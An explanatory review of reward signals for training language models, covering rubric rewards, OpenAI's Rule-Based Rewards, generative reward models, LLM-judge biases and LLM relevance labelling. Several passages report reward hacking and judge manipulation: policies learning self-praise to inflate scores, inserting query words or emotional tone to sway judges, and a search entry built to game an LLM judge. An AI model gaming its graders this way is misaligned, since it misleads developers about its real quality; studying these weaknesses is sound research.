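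The rubric fixes the weights, but the reward still depends on whether the judge marks each criterion as met. Mahmoud and colleagues had several models grade the same replies to medical questions against the same rubrics, then compared their marks with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, mostly because it marked criteria as met when the majority did not.

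A program can add up a rubric's marks, which Wolfe calls explicit aggregation. Under implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria and weights together and gives one overall score. The judge can then allow for a case that the weights handle badly, such as a reply that is polite and brief because it says nothing, but the developer can't see how much each criterion contributed.

In Rubrics as Rewards, a project Wolfe describes, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for grading answers to each medical or scientific question. It worked from a reference answer and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

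### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues developed a method that fits the weights instead of having a developer set them. They wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and without lecturing, and to answer harmless ones. Their general raters hadn't always chosen replies that served these aims. For example, some had favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which didn't help people outside the US.

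The team divided the desired behaviour into 21 small statements called *propositions*, each either true or false of a reply. Several concern tone. One is that the reply contains an apology acknowledging the user's emotional state, and another is that it uses judgemental language. Others are closer to relevance, for example that the reply doesn't follow logically from the conversation. A grader model answers yes or no to each proposition, and the method uses the probability of "yes", written φ. The total reward adds these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, to the score from an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness:

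$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i$$

The sum also includes a few features that combine propositions into overall classes, such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". Because φ is a probability, an uncertain grader gives partial credit. If the refund rubric worked this way and the judge gave a 0.3 probability that the location was present, the polite reply would score 0.65 instead of 1.0.

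To fit the weights, the team had a model write four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that the policy should refuse, these included an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one that complied. For each pair in which reply a should rank above reply b, the fitting procedure minimises a *hinge loss*:

$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_b - R_a)$$

The loss is zero once the better reply's total reward exceeds the other's by at least 1. Total rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 would give a loss of 0.2. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights. The team also tried setting the weights by hand, as in the refund rubric, and the resulting policies generally refused harmless requests more often.

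People labelled only 518 replies, which the team used to improve the grader's prompts. In researchers' ratings, the policy trained with Rule-Based Rewards avoided unsafe content in 97% of cases and answered 97% of harmless requests. A policy trained on a larger set of human safety ratings avoided unsafe content in every case but answered only 85% of harmless requests.

The evidence on tone is more mixed. In a test with smaller policies, 77% of refusals had the ideal style with Rule-Based Rewards and 94% with human ratings, although the policy trained on human ratings also refused about a quarter of harmless requests. When the team cut the human data to 518 replies, only 1% of refusals had the ideal style. Rule-Based Rewards therefore needed far less human labelling to teach a style, but the full set of human ratings produced that style more often. The style scores also came from the same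 kind of grader as the reward, so they could share its mistakes.

The smallest grader was right about 44% of the time on the labelled replies, and the largest 94%. The largest did worst at judging whether a reply was complete and accurate (83%) and reached 98% on whether an apology acknowledged the user's feelings. These figures may be too high, because the team had tuned the graders' prompts on the same labels. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as judging an essay, where explicit rules are difficult to write.

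### Reward models that write out their judgement

A *generative reward model* is a language model trained to write a judgement, and a program reads the score or the winner from that text. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that generative models typically do better than standard ones on some reasoning tasks when both start from the same base model, especially at picking the best of several answers. Generative models are slower, however, because they write text before each score.

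Developers have extended the idea to writing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes Writing-Zero, which trains such a model to compare two pieces of creative writing using a set of writing principles.

Xu and colleagues also train a model to write the rubric. Their system, Rubric-ARM, learns from pairs of replies in which someone has marked the preferred one. One model reads the message and writes criteria, and another uses them to compare the replies. Both receive a reward when the comparison picks the preferred reply. Training alternates between the two models, so that each one learns while the other stays fixed. Nobody has to write criteria by hand, and the preference data, which would normally produce only a score, produces readable reasons.

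Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on ten benchmark measures of agreement with known preferences, compared with 58.9% for the untrained base model prompted to do the same two jobs. A comparison using commercial models suggests that writing a rubric helps even without training. Writing one raised the average from 64.9% to 71.3%, but lowered accuracy on a set of ordinary chat replies from 89.6% to 79.6%. A rubric may omit something that an unguided judge would notice.

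Other recent systems change how the judge uses the criteria:

- *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) scores one reply at a time. It writes a rubric for the request, gives a yes or no with a reason for each criterion, and takes the weighted average.
- *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) lets the judge use tools, and separates hard rules from graded principles. The number of hard rules met comes first, and the principles only decide between replies that tie. If locating the refund were a hard rule, politeness could never make up for leaving it out.
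- Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give the judge source documents that the policy never sees. A shop could similarly give its judge the bank's own record and have it check the date in the reply.
- Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, have a judge compare pairs of replies and change the criteria during training, because a policy can learn to exploit a fixed set. In creative writing, people preferred the trained policy to the original model 70.5% of the time.

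The last result is the most direct evidence for open-ended writing, because people judged the outcome. But it compares the trained policy only with the untrained one, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from changing the criteria.

### Cost, data and transparency

The table below assumes eight replies to one message, as in the earlier examples. The call counts follow from each method's design, and those for pairwise methods include comparing each pair in both orders.

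| Method | What people supply | Scoring calls | What a developer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Thousands of choices | 8, with no text to write | One number per reply |
| Judge giving one mark | Instructions | 8 | The mark and any explanation |
| Judge comparing all pairs | Instructions | 56 | The winner of each pair |
| Judge using one fixed reply | Instructions | 16 | Wins and losses against that reply |
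| Rubric of four criteria, marked separately | Criteria and weights | 32 | Which criteria each reply met |
| Rule-Based Rewards | Propositions, ranking rules and 518 labelled replies | 104 to 144, plus the helpfulness model | A probability and a weight for each proposition |
| Rubric-ARM | Preference pairs | 16, plus writing the rubric | The criteria and the reasoning |

A call to a small reward model costs much less than a call to a large judge that also writes an explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues trained against two judges and note that the one that agreed better with their panel was also much more expensive to run, which they say is partly why developers still use weak judges.

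A rubric is easier to update than a reward model. If the shop decides that replies should no longer apologise, it can edit one line of the rubric and use it the same day. A reward model would need new choices from raters, who would first have to learn the new policy. But raters can recognise a good tone that nobody has managed to describe. Mu and colleagues suggest using explicit rules for faults that are easy to detect and human preferences for qualities that are hard to define. The shop could use a rubric to check whether a reply gives the refund's location and a reward model to score its register.

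A rubric also makes errors easier to trace. When the judge wrongly credits the polite refund reply, the log contains the entry "says where the refund is: met" beside a reply that doesn't include that information. A reward model's log would contain only a high number. But a wrong rubric entry looks as convincing as a correct one, so the developer can find the error only by reading the reply.

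## What biases do LLM judges have?

When the judge in the refund example credits a polite reply with information it doesn't contain, the mistake could be a one-off, or it could recur with every polite reply. To separate these cases, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for a reply y as a sum:

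$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

The first term is the reply's true quality. B is *bias*, an error that depends on features of the reply and recurs every time the judge scores it. The last term, ε, is *noise*, which varies between calls and averages to zero.

Suppose the helpful refund reply deserves a 7 and an effusive one deserves a 6, but the judge adds 1.5 points for effusiveness. The effusive reply then scores 7.5 on average. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single call for each reply ranks the helpful one first about 36% of the time. Averaging 25 calls for each reply cuts the noise to a fifth, because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of calls, but it leaves the bias at 1.5 points. The helpful reply then comes first only 4% of the time, because random errors are rarely large enough to reverse the biased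 ranking.

In GRPO, a judge's bias harms training when it favours some replies in a group over others. A bias that adds the same amount to every reply's reward cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

### Changing one feature at a time

Nobody can observe true quality directly, as Wang and colleagues point out. The usual way around this is to take a reply, change one feature that shouldn't affect its quality, and score both versions. True quality is then the same in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

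$$J(y') - J(y) = B(y') - B(y) + \text{noise}$$

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) applied this method in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* to five language models from 2026 and to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which represent the judges of 2024. Each judge read a question and two answers, one of them known to be better, and chose between them. The researchers then changed one thing, such as the order of the answers, and asked again. Because a judge can give a different verdict even when nothing has changed, they also sent every original prompt twice. Claude Haiku 5.5 picked a different answer in 15% of pairs after the answers were swapped and in 9% after a plain repetition, so the swap accounts for about 6 percentage points.

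The table gives the number of verdicts per 100 that each change altered, beyond those that repetition altered.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Adding an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Claiming that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
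| Naming a strong model as author of the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Rewriting either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

The result of a bias test depends on which answer researchers alter. If they pad only the worse answer, a judge that marks down padding looks accurate, because the penalty pushes it toward the right verdict. Lukassen and colleagues clearly saw the 2026 judges' reaction to padding only when they padded the better answer.

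A judge that changes its verdict may have been wrong to begin with, so *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) counts only the cases that a judge got right before the change.

### Order, length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the chat benchmark MT-Bench in 2023, described three biases in LLM judges, which can favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer or because they wrote it themselves. Position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 judges in the table. It persists in typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Swapping the order of the answers changed 8 to 24 of every 100 verdicts from these models, although every judge was instructed to ignore order.

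The effect of length has reversed in some newer judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, so its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the researchers padded the worse answer and rose to 95% when they padded the better one. The 2026 judges penalised padding, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded. Some penalty is reasonable because the added sentences were redundant, but this one was large enough to make judges choose an answer that was less clear and coherent. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, found that they were more vulnerable to length than to order, and that some still strongly favoured verbose replies.

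A developer can isolate a judge's preference for formatting by removing the headings, bold type and bullet points from a reply without changing its words. Lukassen and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that rich formatting and fake references swayed both LLM and human judges. Some judges' reactions to length and citations have since reversed, so the 2024 result is a poor guide to how current judges treat formatting.

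Reward models pick up preferences for length and neat formatting from the people who label their data. Users chose the longer reply in 65.1% of Chang and colleagues' chatbot comparisons. A reward model trained on those choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, and given only which reply was longer, would score the longer one 0.62 higher. Real reward models are given the whole reply, but not the reasons for the choices. Raters who like neat formatting would pass on that preference in the same way.

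### Confidence, self-praise and agreement

The 2026 judges marked answers down for including an invented citation, which makes an answer look authoritative, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. When the better answer had the citation, the 2026 judges' median accuracy fell from 67% to 31%, and when the worse answer had it, their accuracy rose to 89%. Lukassen and colleagues note that some of the citations were implausible, so the penalty may be sound judgement. Only a test with real citations could settle this.

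LLM judges may favour replies that praise themselves, for example by telling the reader how thorough or helpful they are. Wang and colleagues report that developers have seen policies learn to do this when training against rubrics. In their own experiments they added a bonus for self-praise to the judge's score, so the results don't show how strongly an ordinary judge favours it, though one result hints at this indirectly. After training on instruction-following data, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But a separate LLM judge on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, scored the self-praising policy higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the policy's habits matched that judge's preferences. After training on medical questions, however, the self-praising policy did worse on both kinds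 of test.

A judge can be influenced by other people's opinions if they are included in its prompt. Lukassen and colleagues told judges in the prompt that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. This changed at most 6 verdicts per 100 in the 2026 judges, but up to 27 per 100 in the typed decision models.

A judge may also favour replies that agree with the user, which is harder to isolate because agreement is part of a reply's content. If a customer wrongly insists that the shop never sent the refund, a reply that agrees is pleasant but false, and a judge without the order record can't tell that it's false. A cleaner test would give the judge two replies with the same correct facts, one of which adds "You're right to be annoyed", and ask only about their accuracy.

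Judges can also approve replies too readily, whatever their content. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, an AICET project at the National University of Singapore, 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty computer programs from schools. They recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that some judges even accept answers with no content.

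### Preference for the judge's own or related models

A judge may give its own replies high marks because it is biased or because they are good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, write that earlier studies often confused the two. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference more strictly, as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior reply than a similarly inferior one by another model. The comparison is needed because judges make more mistakes on hard questions, whoever wrote the replies.

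*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that this kind of uncertainty explains almost 90% of measured self-preference. The paper's own experiment removed writing style by having ten language models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, 30 times. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

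Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. After adjustment for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and without two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, the average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points.

Judges gave a selection a higher score when told it was their own. The researchers paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally, and labelled each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "your own selection" label raised the average score by about 0.4 points compared with the other label, whether or not it was true, and all ten judges showed the effect. A developer can avoid this bias by leaving authorship out of the judge's prompt.

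The experiment can't rule out a preference for a familiar writing style, because the judges read no text by any of the models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the replies and the data used in a judge's post-training affect self-preference. However, it measured the bias against the verdicts of three other language models, which could have biases of their own. The preference may also extend to related models. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), earlier studies found that judges favour models that behave like them and, when grading with rubrics, models from their own family.

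In GRPO, all the replies in a group come from the same policy, so any fixed bonus the judge gives to the policy's model family would cancel out. But if the judge favors its own style, replies that happen to sound more like it would score above the rest of their group, and training would move the policy's tone toward the judge's.

### Tone and the judge's character

Tone had the largest effect in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. They used pairs of answers to 150 maths and science questions, including versions that an earlier team had rewritten in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. Both answers to each question reached the correct result, and the judges' instructions listed qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, but not tone. Giving the better answer an emotional tone cut the median accuracy of the 2026 judges from 97% to 30%. An angry tone changed about 80% of verdicts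 and a cheerful one about 44%. Giving the worse answer the same tones had almost no effect.

A judge's rating of one quality can therefore depend on another, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The rewrites may also have reduced the clarity that made the answers better. The researchers say only human ratings of the same answers could separate the two explanations. An angry explanation is also arguably less helpful, so some of the penalty may be deserved.

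With the refund complaint, the effect might run the other way, and a warm reply might get a higher mark for accuracy. The shop could test this by having its judge score "Your bank returned the refund on 3 March. We sent it again this morning" for accuracy alone, with and without an apology in front. The facts are identical, so any consistent difference is bias. The test works less well when the judge is scoring tone, because the apology then changes the reply's true quality as well as the bias, and the shop needs human ratings to separate the two.

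An LLM judge asked about style may rely on something easier to count, such as length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges and people rated how verbose replies were. The judges' ratings correlated with reply length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A long reply with a lot of content isn't necessarily verbose, and the human raters seem to have allowed for that better than the judges.

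Post-training gives each model a characteristic manner and severity, and both can affect its scores as a judge. In the blind ratings by Chae and colleagues, Mistral Large 3 gave other models' selections an average of 6.02 out of 7, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave 3.50. A judge's severity cancels within a GRPO group if it lowers every mark equally. But it matters when a developer sets a pass mark, because a threshold of 5 would be harder to reach with a severe judge than with a lenient one.

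A judge's preference for its own manner would not cancel out. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing models' values, assumes that a model whose behaviour fits a set of values better is better at judging whether others fit them. This is reasonable for values that the developer has written down, but a reserved judge may also treat its own reserve as part of good behaviour. To measure this, a developer could write a plain and a chatty version of the same refund facts and have a plain-spoken and a chatty model score both. Suppose the plain-spoken judge gives the plain version 7.5 and the chatty one 7.0, while the chatty judge gives them 6.0 and 6.5. The judges differ by a full point in how they compare the two versions, and neither overall severity nor a difference in quality that both judges see can explain it.

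### Reducing bias at scoring time

The most dependable remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Each reply then appears once in each position, so any advantage from position cancels. Lukassen and colleagues did this with the typed decision models, which doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Scoring one reply at a time also avoids position bias. Swapping the order does not correct biases related to length or tone.

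A developer can control for length by measuring how a judge's scores rise or fall with it over many replies and subtracting that trend. The adjustment has to be fitted to each judge, because a fixed penalty on long replies would correct GPT-3.5 Turbo but worsen the errors of the 2026 judges, which already give padded replies lower scores. A crude correction would also take away some of the credit that a useful longer reply deserves. The reply that explains the returned payment, for example, is longer than "Refund reissued today" because it contains more information.

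Scoring each criterion separately, which should keep tone from affecting the mark for accuracy, reduced average bias in only one of the eight typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. They asked six questions, about helpfulness, relevance and so on, and averaged the answers. Across the twelve tests, average bias fell from 11.8 to 7.7 verdicts per 100 in that model, stayed the same in another and rose by 0.2 to 3.4 in the other six. Emotional tone still biased all eight. The six criteria were very general, and a specific one such as "says where the refund is" may leave less room for tone to interfere. The results also don't show how judges that write out their reasoning would respond.

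Using judges from several model families helps only if they make different mistakes. Among 2026 judges from four developers, when swapping the order of the answers changed one judge's verdict, it changed a second judge's in 14% of cases, compared with 9% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. A panel could outvote most of those errors. For emotional tone, the figures were 81% and 10%, so a panel would usually repeat the mistake. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that majority voting over one judge's repeated verdicts was an unreliable defence against answers with no content and could make matters worse. Developers can identify the errors a panel would share by running the one-feature tests on each judge before combining them.

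## How far can LLM judgements of relevance be trusted?

Relevance is the easiest quality on which to check an LLM judge against people, because search researchers have collected human judgements of it for decades. Many come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1991. Teams run their search systems on the same questions and documents, and the organisers pool the top results. Soboroff explains in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that the person who invented a question then reads the pooled documents and decides which are relevant. Judging a typical task takes six contractors two to four weeks.

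### The 0–3 scale

Most of the evidence below comes from TREC tasks that use short passages and four relevance grades. In the table's examples, a customer has searched the shop's help pages for "why did my bank return my refund".

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | The passage is about the query and contains the exact answer | A section on why banks return refunds |
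| 2, highly relevant | It has some answer, but an unclear or buried one | A long page on payments with one sentence about closed accounts |
| 1, related | It seems related but doesn't answer the query | Instructions for requesting a refund |
| 0, irrelevant | It has nothing to do with the query | A list of delivery times |

To get a grade from an LLM, a researcher puts these definitions, the query and one passage into a prompt and asks for a number. In longer prompts, the researcher also asks the model to explain its grade, or to consider what the searcher probably wanted and how trustworthy the page is. When researchers need a yes or no, the TREC convention is to count grades 2 and 3 as relevant and 0 and 1 as not relevant. A passage on the right subject that doesn't answer the query therefore counts as not relevant.

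### Guessing the question from the answer

Developers also need to score answers that a model has written. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed an indirect method for systems that look up documents and write an answer from them. An LLM reads only the answer and generates n questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then compares each generated question qᵢ with the real question q, and the score is the average cosine similarity:

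$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(q, q_i)$$

If three generated questions had similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with the real one, the answer would score 0.8. The idea is that a reader should be able to guess the question from a complete and focused answer. The method needs no reference answer and, by design, doesn't check whether the answer is true. "Your refund reached your account on 3 March" would score well for "Where is my refund?" even if the money never arrived. "We don't know where your refund is" would probably score well too, because the question is easy to guess from it.

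Es and colleagues tested the method on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT wrote one normal answer and one deliberately incomplete answer to each question, and two people chose the more relevant one. The formula agreed with them in 78% of cases. ChatGPT agreed with them in 52% of cases when asked to score each answer from 0 to 10, and in 40% when asked to pick the better answer. Guessing would give 50%. The test was small, used an old model, and covered only one kind of flaw, incompleteness.

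*ARES* (2023), which builds a separate judge model for each quality, reports beating this method by an average of 14.4 percentage points in accuracy on answer relevance. That method's formula is still in use, for example in *ragR* (2026), an R package. According to its documentation, an average cosine can range from −1 to 1, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the answer is 80% relevant.

### Nine models and 4,222 passages

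*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI that were available in mid-2024. Each model used three prompts to grade 4,222 passages that seven search systems had ranked in their top ten for 129 queries from TREC's 2021 and 2022 tasks. NIST's assessors had already graded all of these passages.

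When judging relevance as yes or no, most of the larger models agreed with the assessors about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies, although those studies used other collections. On the full scale, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o stayed within the range of agreement between people with every prompt. Grading the whole set with the shortest prompt cost only $2.63 with the larger Llama 3 model and $29.49 with GPT-4.

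Agreement differed between the two kinds of label, which the overall figure does not show. The table gives yes-or-no results for the shortest prompt. The last column is calculated from the other columns and the share of passages that the assessors marked relevant, which was 33%.

| Model | Passages it marked relevant | "Relevant" labels that were right | "Not relevant" labels that were right | False-positive rate |
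|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 98% | about 77% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 49% | 94% | about 48% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 92% | about 47% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 92% | about 35% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 84% | about 15% |

Some of the gap between the two middle columns arises because two thirds of the passages were not relevant. Even a random "not relevant" label would be right 67% of the time, and a random "relevant" label 33% of the time. GPT-4o labelled about as many passages relevant as the assessors did, so this imbalance explains its gap. The other four models labelled more passages relevant than the assessors did. The prompt also affected the labels. GPT-4 labelled 53% of passages relevant, but only 31% when it had to explain its grade.

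Alaofi and colleagues noticed that many of the passages the models had wrongly accepted contained the query's words without answering it. They tested this by adding the query to text that would stay irrelevant, so the right grade was always 0. For one set, they made a new passage for each of the 53 queries from 2021, using 100 words drawn at random from a collection of English texts. The other set had 50 real passages for each combination of model and prompt, all marked irrelevant by both the assessors and the model. The researchers inserted either the whole query at a random point or its words one by one in random places.

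With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of the random passages that contained the whole query. It was fooled more often by the real but irrelevant passages, though the wrong grade was usually only a 1. Most of the models made such errors to some degree, but GPT-4o made few, especially on random text. Grades from the shortest prompt agreed well with the assessors' but were much easier to manipulate, so agreement with people was an imperfect guide to which combinations of model and prompt were safe. The models were better at ignoring an inserted sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer. Among the larger models, only Command-R+ ever graded random text as relevant because of it.

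A judge with this weakness could give the empty refund reply as much credit as the word-overlap rules did, because the reply repeats so much of the customer's message.

### Two studies from 2026

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested whether newer models still overrate passages, using TREC's 2019 and 2020 tasks and four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. On the four-grade scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors had, and 5% to 12% lower. The models rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade, and more often called it somewhat relevant.

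The models gave their chosen grade about as high a probability when they wrongly accepted a passage (0.87 to 0.99 on average) as when they correctly accepted one (0.90 to 0.99). Averaging all the grades, weighted by their probabilities, helps some judges but would therefore change little here.

Yu and colleagues also asked each model to choose between a better and a worse passage, showing each pair in both orders. In 24% to 45% of pairs, the choice changed with the order. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right in 85% to 93% of cases. The models had the most trouble telling passages apart when their grades were close, but they were also inconsistent on nearly a third of the pairs that compared the best passages with irrelevant ones.

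A further test separated answering a query from repeating it. The researchers put one sentence at the start of a passage that both the assessors and the model had marked irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence could be:

- an answer that avoids the query's words, saying that these orange fish get bigger throughout their lives
- a statement that the words "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping
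- the query itself

Most models gave a 1 or a 2 to otherwise irrelevant passages that contained the answer. Yu and colleagues consider this too low, but a 2 seems fair under TREC's definitions because the rest of the passage is irrelevant. Passages that repeated the query often got the top grade. Gemma gave it to most of them, so it graded repeating the query higher than answering it. Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust to this repetition. All four models gave lower grades to passages that were shortened without changing their meaning, which could matter to a shop that wants brief replies.

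*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tests whether models find the same parts of a document useful as people do. It uses two Wikipedia collections from 2009 and 2010, with 120 queries and 10,329 relevant documents in which human assessors had highlighted all the relevant text. The researchers first asked three models for a yes or no on each whole document, for both the relevant documents and irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. On the 2009 collection, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 90% of the relevant documents but also 70% of the irrelevant ones. GPT-4.1-mini accepted 61% of the relevant documents and 22% of the irrelevant ones, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 57% and 19%. The two GPT models were too strict, so developers can't assume that every LLM judge is lenient.

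In the main experiment, the models saw six examples of human highlighting and then highlighted the relevant text in each relevant document. People had also highlighted 53% to 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini chose, depending on the collection and the examples, and the model found 67% to 84% of the human highlights. Llama did worse, and in one setting it highlighted more than half of the document in 81% of cases. Both models had more trouble when the relevant text was a small part of a long document or was spread across several places.

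These figures are hard to interpret because there is little information for these collections on how closely a second person would have matched the first. The highlighting was also a separate task from the yes-or-no decision, so the highlights don't necessarily show why a model accepted a document.

Saha and colleagues found only a weak link between the number of query words in a document and Llama wrongly judging it relevant (rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.28). They present this as contrary to Alaofi and colleagues' result. But search systems had already ranked all these documents highly, so most of them probably contained many of the query's words, which leaves little variation to measure. Experiments that insert the words are stronger evidence because they change nothing else. Neither 2026 study used a leading model, and GPT-4o's resistance in the earlier tests suggests that leading models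 would make fewer of these errors.

### Can LLM labels replace human assessors?

Search researchers usually care less about individual labels than about which of several systems is better. The main argument for using LLM labels is that a judge that overrates every system's results equally still leaves the systems in the same order. There is good evidence for this argument. Upadhyay and colleagues compared LLM and human rankings of 75 entries to a TREC task in 2024 and found a correlation of 0.89 (Kendall's tau), so the two rankings disagreed on about 5.5% of pairs. They concluded that LLM labels could replace fully manual ones for ranking systems. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites similar results for Portuguese collections, except on two measures that count relevant results in the top ten.

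A second argument is that assessors are only stand-ins for the people who search. Microsoft's Bing has reportedly used LLM labels alongside expert labellers since late 2022. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), Bing's developers chose a prompt that agreed with feedback from real searchers, and found its labels substantially better than those of outside human labellers. They still check the labels regularly against trained assessors. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) also mentions studies in which LLM labels were at least as accurate as those of human annotators.

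In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the 2024 data. Some of the 75 entries were so weak that any judge could rank them correctly, which raised the overall correlation. Among the 20 best entries, the correlation was only 0.51, so the two rankings disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. Researchers need to compare these top systems to show an improvement. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be noise, because people had judged only 27 queries. Correlations also tend to fall when systems are close in quality.

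Soboroff, who works at NIST and co-authored Upadhyay and colleagues' study, objects on principle to using a model's judgements as the answer key for scoring search systems. He argues that judging relevance and searching are the same problem, since both require predicting which documents are relevant, so anyone who trusted a model's judgements would use it as the search system. If its judgements are used as the answer key instead, no system can score higher than the model would. A better system would lose points for leaving out a passage that the model had wrongly marked relevant. Soboroff accepts that a human answer key also limits scores, but there the limit is human judgement, which search systems exist to serve. He would allow a model to write the key if it had more information than the systems under test, for example because it had learned from human judgements on the same questions.

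This argument is strongest when a system is about as good as the judge. A judge can still rank much weaker systems correctly. The evidence therefore supports using LLM labels to discard poor systems and having people choose between the best ones. Balog and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour.

### When the system and its judge are related

Clarke and Dietz had also submitted an entry designed to exploit LLM judging. Their team collected the top results of 15 search systems, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked them mainly by its preferences. The entry came 5th with the LLM judge and 28th with human assessors, even though the team's prompt was only similar to the official judge's, not identical.

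An honest developer can get the same result by using an LLM to improve a search system and a related one to evaluate it. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned of this circularity. Clarke and Dietz simulated it by reordering the results of every 2024 entry according to the official LLM judge's grades. Human assessors' labels showed that this improved the systems, but it also made the judge unreliable for comparing them. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the best passages first, twelve systems now scored above 0.95 with the LLM judge but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Among the five best systems, the LLM judge and the human assessors disagreed about which system was better in seven of the ten pairs.

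Balog and colleagues found a related effect without reusing the judge's own grades. On the 2019 data, they built an ideal ranking by sorting passages by their human grades. Under those grades, it scored 0.89 and a ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.75. When the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, the ideal ranking scored 0.86 and Flash's scored 0.95. This judge also favoured rankings by older models from outside the Gemini family.

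The researchers call this a bias towards LLM-based rankings. However, their ideal ranking was built from the human grades, so it was bound to do well on them, and a second group of assessors might also have scored it lower. Without a second group's grades, we can't tell how much of the reversal is bias and how much is ordinary disagreement. Shared writing style doesn't seem to be the cause. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote passages from a sample of 4,000 query-passage pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade the new versions higher overall.

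Training a policy against a judge creates the same circularity. Checking the result with a related judge may miss a false gain, because the two judges could make similar mistakes.

### From passages to replies

A shop can adapt the query-insertion test by taking replies its staff have rejected as unhelpful, adding the customer's question to each, and scoring them again. If the scores rise, training on them would teach the policy to repeat the question.

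The agreement on system rankings is less useful to the shop. It comes from averaging over many queries, which lets errors on single passages partly cancel out. GRPO compares only the replies to one message, so a single wrongly accepted reply can have a large effect. Training also changes the policy's writing in response to the judge's scores, whereas the writers of most search passages knew nothing about the judge.

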